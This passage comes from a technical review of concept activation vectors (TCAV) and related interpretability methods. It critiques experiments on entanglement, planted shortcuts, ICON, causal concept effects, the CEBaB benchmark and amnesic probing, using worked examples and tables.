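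For cabs, all four networks remained accurate without captions and had high scores for "image". For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the score for "image" both rose with the noise. Kim and colleagues conclude that the score closely tracks what the networks relied on.

The evidence for this is thin. The paper reports results for only two of the three classes, and the cab results hardly test the method, because a score that was always high would have matched them too. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the cucumber results, where a score unrelated to the networks would still put the four networks in the right order one time in 24.

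Accuracy without captions is also an imperfect measure of how much a network uses the captions. Suppose a network adds 5 to the cucumber logit for the vegetable and another 5 for the word, and needs only 4 to choose "cucumber". Removing the caption leaves its accuracy at 100%, the same as for a network that ignores captions. The test therefore shows whether the image is sufficient, but not whether the caption affects the logit. Putting the word "cab" on a picture of a cucumber would test that better.

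Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge from saliency maps whether a network relied more on the image or the caption. The participants were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a poor result for saliency maps, but it doesn't compare them directly with TCAV, because the participants saw no TCAV scores.

### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues' Elements images allow much tighter control. Each image contains several simple objects, and the researchers choose which colours, shapes, textures, sizes and positions may occur together. A class such as "striped triangles" requires a single object that is both striped and triangular, so a network can't identify the class just by detecting stripes somewhere in the image.

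They trained networks on three versions of the data:

- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles may be red, though triangles may have other colours too.
- In the third, everything red is a triangle and every triangle is red.

In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles", which is the right answer. In the second version, "red" also had a high score, even though the definition of the class hadn't changed.

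Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the CAV. They infer that the model probably doesn't use red, because it misclassified none of the 2,374 images that contained striped triangles, out of 5,000 test images.

This doesn't follow, because a model can use red without making errors. Suppose a model looks for an object that is striped and either triangular or red. Every red object in the second version of the data is a triangle, so this rule gives the right answer for every possible image, including the 2,374 images and the other 2,626. A model could also find all the striped triangles by their shape but be more confident when they are red. The absence of errors shows only that the model doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle.

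A better test would be to draw striped red squares, which never occur in the second version, and see whether the model classifies them as striped triangles. One could also recolour a striped triangle and measure the change in its logit. Until these tests are done, the high score for red could mean that the CAV for red also points towards triangles, that the network has learned to use red as evidence for a triangle, or both.

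TCAV also succeeded in a test on Elements. The network had to use position to recognize the class "striped triangles on the left", and the TCAV scores reflected this. CAVs trained on examples with stripes or triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores of CAVs trained on the same features on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs.

### How a CAV becomes entangled

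Nicolson and colleagues call the first explanation entanglement. By their definition, the CAV $v$ for red is entangled with triangles if

$$a^{+} \cdot v > a^{-} \cdot v$$

for every activation $a^{+}$ of an image with a triangle and every activation $a^{-}$ of an image without one. In other words, the CAV for red also sorts images perfectly by whether they contain a triangle.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 if the image contains a triangle and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it contains something red and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the class logit rises by 4 for each unit of the first activation and doesn't depend on the second. The gradient is then (4, 0) everywhere.

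Let a quarter of the comparison pictures contain a triangle and none of them contain red, so their average is (0.25, 0). If red and triangles are unrelated, a quarter of the red pictures contain a triangle too, and their average is (0.25, 1). Subtracting one average from the other gives the CAV (0, 1), and the sensitivity is

$$(4, 0) \cdot (0, 1) = 0 .$$

Now let only triangles be red. The red pictures average (1, 1), the difference is (0.75, 1), and dividing by its length of 1.25 gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity becomes

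$$(4, 0) \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = 2.4 .$$

The TCAV score for red is 1, although the network still ignores red. The CAV also meets the definition of entanglement. Its inner product is 0.6 with a triangle that isn't red, 1.4 with a red triangle, and 0 with a picture that has neither red nor a triangle.

In this example the entanglement comes from the choice of pictures. It can also come from the network, if the lower layers have learned to represent red and triangles in similar ways because the two often occurred together in training. An analyst can remove the entanglement in the pictures by collecting red examples of every shape, but this may not remove the entanglement in the network.

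Nicolson and colleagues measured the similarity between CAVs as the cosine of the angle between them. In the first version of the data, the CAVs for red and triangle showed no positive association. In the second, the association was positive but small, and in the third, the two CAVs were almost as similar as different CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarities. A CAV for red therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green", even when the data are balanced, so a low score for blue may partly repeat a high score for red.

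In the third version, red and triangles always occur together, so no score based on those images alone can show which of the two the network uses.

Comparison examples can also entangle concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random comparison pictures, the linear classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using pictures in which the sign was absent raised the accuracy to between 60 and 75%, but it also made the CAVs for opposite signs slightly similar. The CAV for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vessels and zero or negative similarities with all the others.

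They suspect that the shared comparison set is the cause. If both CAVs run from "no vessels" to "some kind of vessels", both contain the direction "vessels are present". Comparing regular vessels directly with irregular ones would remove this shared part.

None of this was apparent from the TCAV scores. Irregular and atypical signs had high scores for "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed between layers. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful scores, so a plausible result is weak evidence that the CAV represents the right concept.

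### When the classifier points away from the concept

A CAV can also point in a different direction from its concept even when no other concept is correlated with it. *Navigating Neural Space* attributes this to linear classifiers being designed to separate two sets of activations. The direction that best separates them may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

Suppose a concept raises the first activation by 1 and doesn't change the second, so its true direction is (1, 0). The lighting of the photograph shifts both activations together. A good classifier will subtract some of the second activation from the first, because this cancels the effect of the lighting and makes the concept easier to detect. Its weight on the second activation is therefore negative, although the concept doesn't affect that activation.

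The paper works out the size of this effect. If the shared variation has a variance of 1 along the direction $(\sin\varphi, \cos\varphi)$ and each activation also has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the best direction for separating the two sets is

$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\varphi}\right).$$

When the lighting affects both activations equally, $\varphi$ is 45 degrees. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the classifier's direction is (1, −2/3), which is 34 degrees away from the concept's true direction. Suppose the gradient of the logit is (1, 2). The slope along the concept's true direction is 1. Along the classifier's direction (before scaling it to length one), the slope is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3, which has the wrong sign. If every photograph had this gradient, the score would be 0 instead of 1.

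The scale of an activation causes a similar problem. The paper proves that multiplying one activation by 10 divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by 10. But the concept now moves that activation ten times as far, so the weight should have increased.

Suppose the concept's direction and the classifier's weights are both (1, 1), and the gradient is (3, −1). The slope along either is 2. If the first activation is then multiplied by 10, and the weights that later layers apply to it are divided by 10, the network's outputs stay the same but the gradient becomes (0.3, −1). The concept's direction is now (10, 1), and the slope along it is still 3 − 1 = 2. The classifier's weights are now (0.1, 1), and the slope along them is 0.03 − 1 = −0.97. Multiplying all the activations by 10 would not have changed the sign of either slope, but a classifier's weights can give the wrong sign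 in layers whose activations have very different scales.

The paper's proposed correction, a "pattern-CAV", reduces to the difference of means when inputs either have the concept or lack it. To test it on networks with known concepts, the paper took pairs of images that were identical except for the concept and treated the difference in their activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's CAV. The support vector machine was better at telling which images had the concept, so high accuracy does not guarantee a good direction.

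#### What the correction does to the scores

The first test used a linear model with two inputs. The model's weights were (1, −1) and the concept's direction was (1, 1), so the model's true sensitivity to the concept was 1 − 1 = 0. The support vector machine's CAV gave a positive, negative or zero sensitivity depending on the direction of the unrelated noise. The difference of means gave zero in every case.

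A second test used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds. The paper defined ten classes, each by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so a network could succeed only by using the defining part. That part's TCAV score should therefore be far from 0.5, and the paper reports the distance |TCAV − 0.5|, which can be at most 0.5.

VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 reached the maximum of 0.5 when the CAV was computed as the difference of means. They fell short with CAVs from classifiers, although most of these classifiers were over 90% accurate on new images. Maps of the sensitivities suggest that noise was the cause. In VGG16, the classifier's CAV gave correctly positive contributions at a bird's wing, but noise elsewhere in the picture added negative contributions, which sometimes outweighed the wing's and made the total negative.

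In ResNet18, every kind of CAV reached 0.5. The paper explains that the sensitivity in this network spreads over the whole picture, so noise in the background matters less. A simpler reason may be that the activations came from the output of the last block. The part of the network above that point is affine, so a random CAV would reach 0.5 as easily as a perfect one.

The test uses |TCAV − 0.5|, which is the same for a score of 0 as for a score of 1. But a defining part should *raise* the logit, so 1 is right and 0 is badly wrong. The test also includes no concepts that the network should ignore. Because of these two weaknesses, a method that always returned extreme scores would pass.

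An experiment that doesn't depend on the score gives better evidence that the new direction is an improvement. The paper stamped a time onto 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin photographs, so that networks would learn the stamp as a shortcut. It then trained the networks further with a penalty on the square of their sensitivity to the stamp. If the CAV is right, this should stop the networks from relying on the stamp. The table gives the accuracy on test pictures that all carry the stamp.

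| Network | No correction | Support vector machine | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The difference of means was best for all four networks, though the advantage is large only for VGG16.

Using a difference of means does not prevent entanglement, however. The CAV for red that pointed towards triangles was computed that way. A support vector machine would have given the correct CAV, (0, 1), because the comparison pictures lie at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the red triangles at (1, 1), so the boundary with the widest margin is horizontal.

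The difference of means keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets, including triangles. A classifier can discount triangles if they aren't needed to separate the two sets, but it also adds directions that only help cancel noise. Which error is worse depends on whether the unwanted variation is correlated with the concept. In real networks, classifiers don't reliably avoid entanglement either, as the CAVs from Elements show. The paper leaves the separation of correlated concepts to future research.

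### Planted shortcuts

The stamp is a planted shortcut, a feature that researchers add to one class so that a network learns to rely on it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used planted shortcuts to test whether an explanation can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect.

Their main task was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They gave the images of one class, "pre-puberty", a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that the network had learned this shortcut, they added the same feature to images that the network assigned to other classes and measured the fraction whose prediction changed to "pre-puberty", which they call the spurious score. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if the score was above 0.85, and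 as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. This is a stronger check than accuracy without captions, because it directly measures the added feature's effect on the prediction.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them specifically. It did not reliably detect the blur, even though the network's predictions depended heavily on it. TCAV rarely indicated that normal networks relied on the shortcuts.

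They then looked only at scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The score distributions of networks with and without a shortcut did not differ significantly. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but it is what one would expect. A score for "wrist" measures the network's response to wrists, and there's no particular reason for that to change when the network also learns to read a tag.

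They also showed explanations of a dog-breed classifier to 200 people and asked how likely they would be to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a network that relied on a shortcut, the median answers were:

| Explanation | Told about possible shortcuts | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 2 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad, a kind of saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
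| None | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had TCAV scores and knew what to look for rejected the network. This supports using TCAV to test a suspicion, but it also means that unremarkable scores are no reason to think a network is free of shortcuts.

### Correlated concepts and ICON

In that study, it was obvious which shortcuts might cause a problem. Auditors more often have a long list of correlated concepts, such as age, income and employment. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that testing such concepts separately produces false alarms. Their method, ICON, considers all the concepts together and estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each one explains. When several concepts explain the same variance, ICON assigns the shared part to the strongest.

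The study did measure TCAV, under the name "CAV-classic", but it changed the score in two ways. It first computed

$$\frac{|\,\text{TCAV} - 0.5\,|}{0.5} ,$$

so that 0.5 becomes 0 and both 0 and 1 become 1. It then divided each result by the sum over all the concepts, so that they add up to 100%. A second version, "CAV-signal", did the same with CAVs from the difference of means.

In the main experiment, Rane and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks to classify skin lesions. They added the circular border of a microscope lens to between 0 and 90% of the melanoma images. They audited each network with 18 concepts, nine for image artifacts and nine for the diagnoses, so an equal share for each concept would be 5.6%.

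One test concerned a time stamp that appeared in no training image. They took a network that had learned to rely partly on the lens and gave it test images in which the stamp was increasingly correlated with the lens. The correct answer, by their reasoning, was zero. These are the shares that each method assigned to the stamp in the last two layers:

| Method | Share for the time stamp |
|---|---|
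| TCAV, rescaled ("CAV-classic") | 0.5% to 11%, with swings between similar test sets |
| TCAV with difference of means, rescaled ("CAV-signal") | about 9% |
| ICON | below 1% |

In another test, the network audited for the lens had never seen it in training. The scores from both versions of TCAV remained high and drifted up and down as the correlation between lens and melanoma increased, while ICON's score stayed below 1%.

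This is evidence that TCAV results can depend on correlations in the test images, not just on the network. But the size of the failure is hard to judge, because one of the two layers is the logits. The upper part of the network is affine there, so any single CAV gives a rescaled value of 1 for every concept, whether or not the network uses that concept. Only averaging over several CAVs, or differentiating something other than the logit, could give a low value at that layer.

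The right answer is also less certain than in the X-ray study. Rane and colleagues assume that the stamp's true importance is zero. The network can't have learned to rely on a stamp that wasn't in its training images, but an unfamiliar stamp may still change its output. They could have tested their assumption by adding the stamp to images and measuring how the predictions changed, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the tag.

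ICON also differs from TCAV in that it doesn't use the network's gradient. It measures how strongly a layer encodes a concept after accounting for the other concepts. The difference is small at the logits, because whatever explains the logits explains the output. In that layer, ICON's share for the lens rose from about 0 to 43% as the shortcut became stronger, while the accuracy that the networks gained from the lens rose from 0.2 to 7 percentage points. At earlier layers, a concept could explain a lot of variance that the rest of the network doesn't use.

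Rane and colleagues also ran a simulation with 90 small networks and 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the images. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that it causes. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 at two internal layers, while the best of seven alternatives had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. The seven included both versions of TCAV, but unlike ICON, TCAV isn't designed to estimate variance shares. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that part of the error for CAVs reflects this difference in scale. They left CAVs out of their experiments on brain scans.

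ICON's rule for shared variance is a convention. In the third version of Elements, red and triangles always occur together, so the rule would have to assign their shared variance to one of them, and no one could tell from the images whether that assignment was right.

### Errors of direction and errors of counting

A TCAV score can be wrong because the CAV points in the wrong direction, or because counting the signs of the sensitivities along the CAV misrepresents them. The small network that ignores red shows the difference between these two errors. Triangles stay in 25% of the comparison pictures, while the share of red pictures that contain a triangle varies.

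| Red pictures with a triangle | CAV before scaling | Sensitivity to "red" | TCAV score for "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (0.75, 1) | 2.40 | 1 |
| 50% | (0.25, 1) | 0.97 | 1 |
| 26% | (0.01, 1) | 0.04 | 1 |
| 25% | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 24% | (−0.01, 1) | −0.04 | 0 |

The sensitivity to triangles is 4. In the first row, averaging the sensitivities would still mislead an analyst, because red would seem to matter 60% as much as triangles. This error comes from the CAV's direction, so no other way of summarising the sensitivities would remove it. In the third row, the CAV is off by only half a degree. A mean of 0.04 would correctly suggest that red hardly matters, but the score is as high as it is for triangles because it counts positive sensitivities regardless of their size.

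The Elements result may well be a mixture of the two. The CAVs for red and triangle were only slightly similar in the second version of the data, yet the score for red was high. Comparing the mean sensitivities for the two concepts would show how much the count exaggerated the result, but it wouldn't rule out that the network uses red.

Replacing the CAV and keeping the count removed VGG16's errors on FunnyBirds, so those errors came from the direction. In the linear model with a true sensitivity of zero, the error came from the count. The difference of means finds the right direction there, but a count of signs can't represent a sensitivity of zero. If ResNet18's scores on FunnyBirds came from an affine upper part, its perfect results were also due to the count.

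For the time stamp in the ICON study, switching to the difference of means stopped the swings, which suggests that unstable directions caused them. The stamp still had a share of about 9%. This may come from the counting, since a tiny sensitivity with a consistent sign gets the full rescaled score of 1. The direction could also be wrong, since the stamp appeared only on images with the lens, which the network did rely on. Because the same image exists with and without the stamp, one could compute the stamp's true direction from such pairs and take the mean sensitivity along it. If the mean were close to zero while the count remained high, the error would come from the counting.

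## Being sensitive to a concept and using it

Even if a CAV points in exactly the right direction, and the analyst reports the size of every sensitivity as well as its sign, the analyst still doesn't know whether the network uses the concept. A sensitivity is the effect of adding a little more of the concept, and real inputs may never contain any more of it.

### Four questions about one concept

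Suppose a layer has two activations, $a$ and $b$, and the network computes its zebra logit from them as $2a + 3b$. The activation $b$ responds to a printed watermark, but none of the network's input photographs has one, so $b$ is always zero.

The analyst can still compute a CAV for watermarks, because concept examples don't have to resemble the network's usual inputs. If the concept examples are watermarked pictures with $b = 1$, and the comparison examples are the same pictures without the watermark, the difference of means is (0, 1). Every zebra then has a sensitivity of

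$$(2, 3) \cdot (0, 1) = 3 ,$$

and the TCAV score is 1. The mean sensitivity is 3 too, compared with only 2 along $a$. Yet deleting the term $3b$ from the formula wouldn't change the logit of a single photograph.

One can ask four questions about the watermark, or about any other concept:

- Can one read the concept off the activations?
- Would a little more of it raise the output?
- How much does the concept contribute to the output for this input?
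- Would the output differ if this input lacked the concept?

For the watermark, the answers are yes, yes, nothing and no. The answers to the last two questions differ when a network has more evidence than it needs. Let $a$ stand for stripes and $b$ for a mane, let the logit be $4\min(a + b, 1)$, and take a zebra with $a = b = 1$. The logit is still 4 without either one of the features, but 0 without both. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would assign each feature a contribution of 2, although removing either one alone changes nothing.

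The next table shows the answers to the questions for concept $b$ in five cases. The concept is encoded in all five, and the contributions are computed using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

| Logit | Input | Sensitivity to $b$ | Contribution of $b$ | Drop in the logit without $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2a + 3b$ | $a = 1$, $b = 0$ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $2a + 3b$ | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
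| $2a$ | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $4\min(b, 1)$ | $b = 2$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $4\min(a + b, 1)$ | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The fourth row shows saturation, where the network is not sensitive to a concept it uses. In this reference, whether a model uses a concept depends on the last column, and one input isn't enough to determine this. For example, the network in the last row would need the stripes to recognize a zebra whose mane is out of the picture.

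### Two views of a high sensitivity

Schnoor and colleagues take the sensitivities to show whether a network uses a concept for its prediction. Gupta and Narayanan similarly claim that, for a single input, the sign of the sensitivity reveals whether the concept had an effect.

The best argument for this view is that sensitivities depend on the part of the network that makes the decision. The accuracy of a linear classifier depends only on the layers below the cut, so it stays high even if every later layer discards the concept. A gradient passes through those layers. In the third row of the table, the logit doesn't depend on $b$ and the sensitivity is correctly zero, even though one can decode $b$ from the activations. Rane and colleagues describe CAV methods as an attempt to close this gap between what one can decode and what the network uses.

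Schrouff and colleagues disagree. They write that a high directional derivative means that the gradient aligns with the CAV, but "does not quantify the role this direction played in the model's ...". A step along the CAV might raise the probability of the class from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. They connect the problem to saturation, but the watermark is a better example of their point. Its logit is linear, so it never saturates, and the sensitivity of 3 exactly predicts the effect of a step of any length. The watermark still plays no part in any decision, because its contribution is the slope multiplied by the amount of watermark, which is zero.

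Defenders of sensitivity can reply that past decisions aren't always what matters. Suppose a picture agency starts to watermark its photographs. Now $b$ is 1, the zebra logit rises by 3, and the network may label some horses as zebras. Removing watermarks from the old photographs couldn't have revealed this, because they had none. Similarly, someone deciding whether a network is safe to use at a new hospital, with its own tags and scanners, needs to know how the network would respond to inputs that haven't occurred yet.

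The reply is a good one, but it supports a narrower claim than the one about use. It treats the sensitivity as a forecast, which holds only if the new inputs really move the activations along the CAV and the slope keeps its sign over the whole distance. The slope may also be an accident. If $w_b$ is the weight on $b$, the loss $L$ changes with it at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} \times b ,$$

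where $z$ is the logit. This is zero whenever $b$ is zero, so training never moves the weight away from its random starting value. (Weight decay, a common addition to training, would shrink the weight but not change its sign.) Another training run could just as easily produce −3, and the score would be 0 instead of 1. A score of 1 is then a fact about this network that's worth knowing before the watermarked pictures arrive, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about watermarks.

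Schrouff and colleagues therefore have the better argument about whether a model uses a concept for its predictions. The analyst already has the CAV $v$ and the whole list of activations $a$ for each zebra photograph, so checking how much $v \cdot a$ varies among the photographs takes little extra work. If it hardly varies, differences in the concept can't explain much about why the network treats the photographs differently, however large the sensitivity is.

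### Changing the concept in the picture

The most direct way to find out whether a concept matters is to change it and run the network again. Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this idea into a measure. Kim had also led the work on TCAV. For a concept $C$ and a classifier $f$ that outputs the probability of a class for an image $I$, the causal concept effect is

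$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)] .$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, and $do(C = 1)$ means adding the concept to an image while leaving everything else unchanged, which differs from selecting images that already contain it. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a data set in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. A network that recognises bicycles and ignores cars will output "bicycle" more often for images with cars, because those images tend to contain bicycles. Editing the cars out does not change the output, so the causal effect of cars is zero.

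They tested this on the images of red and green bars that Schrouff and colleagues later reused. The network had to classify each bar as horizontal or vertical. A program draws the bars, so the researchers could redraw each one in the other colour and measure the exact effect of the change. When both colours were equally common in both classes, colour had no effect, and the TCAV score also indicated no effect. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour, and the causal effect of colour was still 0, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

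Goyal and colleagues blame the correlation between colour and orientation, which would entangle the CAV for colour with orientation. But correlation can't fully explain false alarms on such images, because Schrouff and colleagues also got them with balanced colours.

A 2020 expanded version of the paper reports on four more networks. The fourth column is the average output for red bars minus that for green bars, with no redrawing.

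| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Causal effect of colour | Red bars minus green bars | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the classes are equally common, any network that always gets the orientation right must have values of 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 in the fourth column, whether or not it uses colour. In the first row, for instance, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, a difference of 0.20. The measured values are close to these four, so they reflect the data much more than they reflect what the network relies on.

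Goyal and colleagues write that TCAV also relies purely on correlations. That overstates the problem, because the score depends on the network's gradient. TCAV puts the four networks in the right order, apart from a tie, but this isn't evidence that it detects the effect itself. Colour had a larger effect in the networks whose training data had a stronger correlation, so the simple difference between red and green bars gives the same order. A more informative comparison is between the network from the 90% experiment, which had a score of 1.0 and no effect, and the one in the second row, which had a score of 0.96 and an effect of 0.39. The network that ignored colour had the higher score, although the two results come from different versions of the paper.

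Results for photographs were similar. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object onto pictures of bathrooms and showers and varied how often it appeared in each class. They chose these classes because the two are easy to confuse, and networks tended to ignore the object when the scenes were easy to tell apart.

| Bathrooms with the object | Showers with the object | Causal effect of the object | TCAV score |
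|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

From the second row to the last, the effect doubles but the score rises by only 0.06. The score can therefore be near 1 whether the effect is moderate or very strong.

#### When nobody can redraw the picture

For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues train a second network, a conditional variational autoencoder, to produce the altered images. It learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from that list together with the class and concept labels. Changing only the concept label should then add or remove the concept and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The researchers can start from a random list, which gives a pair of invented images, or from the list for a real photograph.

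In one example, a classifier was trained on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a photograph of a person with glasses a probability of 0.88 for "woman", which fell to 0.40 when the generator removed the glasses. For a classifier trained on less lopsided data (60% and 40%), removing the glasses from another photograph only lowered the probability from 0.94 to 0.92.

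For the bars, the estimates from invented images were close to the true values, at 0.02, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.59 in the order of the table. Those from real images were much too low for the last three networks, at 0.04, 0.26 and 0.30. No exact effect was available for blond hair in celebrity portraits, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with those from another image generator. Part of the agreement could therefore come from errors that both generators make.

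All of this assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. A generator that removes blond hair may also darken the eyebrows, and the measured effect would then include both changes. Goyal and colleagues must also assume that no unlabelled factor influences both the concept and the image. They suggest two checks, which they ran on coloured digits. Changing the digit itself should have a large effect, and the estimate was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2 for ten classes. Changing a label assigned by coin flip should have no effect, and the estimate was 0.003. They acknowledge that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

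### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

People can edit text more carefully than a generator can. For *CEBaB*, paid workers rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else the same. A worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint about it, or delete any mention of the lobster. The 2,299 original reviews became 15,089 texts. For each text, five people then judged the opinion expressed about each aspect, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars.

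The benchmark uses language models that predict the star rating. The true effect of an edit on a model is the change in the probability that the model gives each rating. These effects were large and sensible. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and people's ratings by 1.84. For noise, the figures were 0.75 and 0.72. The models clearly used these concepts, so a good explanation method should be able to predict the effects.

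TCAV's usual score is a count over a whole class, so it can't predict what happens to one review. For this test, *CEBaB* instead uses the raw sensitivities at that review, one for each rating, passed through tanh. The CAV points from reviews that don't mention the aspect to reviews that do, whether they praise it or complain about it.

The table gives the average errors for BERT. The error in direction is 0 if the predicted and true effects point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The error in size depends only on their lengths, and the overall error is the distance between the two effects.

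| Method | Error in direction | Error in size | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| TCAV sensitivities | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Another real review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Removing the aspect from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The method in the third row is simple. To predict what would happen if the food were bad, it finds a different review with bad food and otherwise similar opinions, runs the model on it and takes the difference between the outputs for the two reviews. It had a slightly lower overall error than TCAV and much lower errors in direction and size. TCAV's error in direction was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models and all three versions of the task (two, three or five ratings), which is no better than guessing.

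The way *CEBaB* defines the CAV probably explains much of this. If a review praises the food, one edit might turn the praise into a complaint and another might delete it. TCAV makes the same prediction for both edits because it has only one sensitivity to "food" at that review. Deleting praise lowers the rating, while deleting a complaint raises it. A CAV that points from "no mention" to "mention" can't distinguish these cases by itself, so good predictions for some edits would come with bad predictions for others. *CEBaB* notes that TCAV has no information about the direction of the edit. That isn't a complete explanation, since the method in the last row doesn't have this information either. But that method starts from the actual activations, which differ between praise and complaint.

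The error in size seems to have another cause. Suppose the predicted effects are at right angles to the true ones, as an average error of 1.00 suggests, and suppose that all the true effects have the same length $e$ and all the predictions the same length $p$. The two errors then give

$$\sqrt{e^2 + p^2} = 0.82 \quad \text{and} \quad e - p = 0.78 ,$$

with the solution $e \approx 0.82$ and $p \approx 0.04$. Real lengths vary, so this is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that TCAV predicted almost no effect for most edits. That is what one would expect from a slope for one unit of activation, if an edit moves the activations much further than one unit.

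The same thing may explain TCAV's better results with only two ratings. Its overall errors were about 0.30, half those of a random guess, and its errors in size were almost the same. Predictions close to zero would produce this pattern, and they are fairly accurate when many edits barely change the output.

*CEBaB* is therefore good evidence against using a raw sensitivity to predict how an edit will affect one input. It is weaker evidence about the TCAV score, because it didn't use the score or test how well any method estimates a concept's average effect across reviews, which is closer to the score's purpose. A fairer test would use a CAV pointing from bad-food reviews to good-food reviews and multiply the sensitivity by the distance between the two groups.

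#### How clean are the edits?

By the benchmark's own standard, 99% of the workers' edits succeeded, meaning that a majority of judges agreed that the aspect now had the intended value. This doesn't guarantee that nothing else changed. One published pair consists of two edits of the same review, the first meant to express a negative opinion of the ambiance and the second meant to hide that opinion. The reviewer "hated" an afternoon at the restaurant in the first and "loved" it in the second. The ratings were one star and five, but the two texts differ in their opinion of the whole visit, not just the ambiance. In another example, the edit replaced a remark that this was a hotel restaurant with a remark that it was extremely loud, which also removed the information about the hotel.

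In 176 pairs of texts, both were edits of the same original with the same goal. The two texts in most pairs differed by at most one star. This variation is modest compared with the effect of food, but not compared with the 0.75-star effect of noise level. Averaging over many reviews reduces such random differences, but it does not reduce a tendency for workers to change the general tone as well.

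*LIBERTy* (2026), a more recent benchmark for explanations of language models, takes its altered texts from an explicit causal model of the data, so a change to one concept also changes whatever that concept causes. This avoids assuming that everything else stays the same, but it measures the concept's total effect rather than the effect of changing that concept alone. If bad service makes a meal late and cold, the total effect of service includes the effect of the cold food, while an edit to the service alone leaves the food warm. *LIBERTy* calls the size of the resulting change in a model's prediction "sensitivity", but unlike sensitivity in TCAV, it comes from a whole change of concept and not from a gradient.

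### Removing a concept from the activations

One can also edit the activations instead of the input. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a model that predicts words in a sentence. They wanted to know whether BERT uses the grammatical information it encodes, such as whether a word is a noun or where a phrase begins.

Elazar and colleagues train a linear classifier to recognise the property, then remove the directions it uses from the activations. They repeat this on what remains until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the altered activations. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. Before any directions were removed, the model predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

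| Property | Accuracy of the linear classifier | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Parts of speech, 12 kinds | 92% | 32% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
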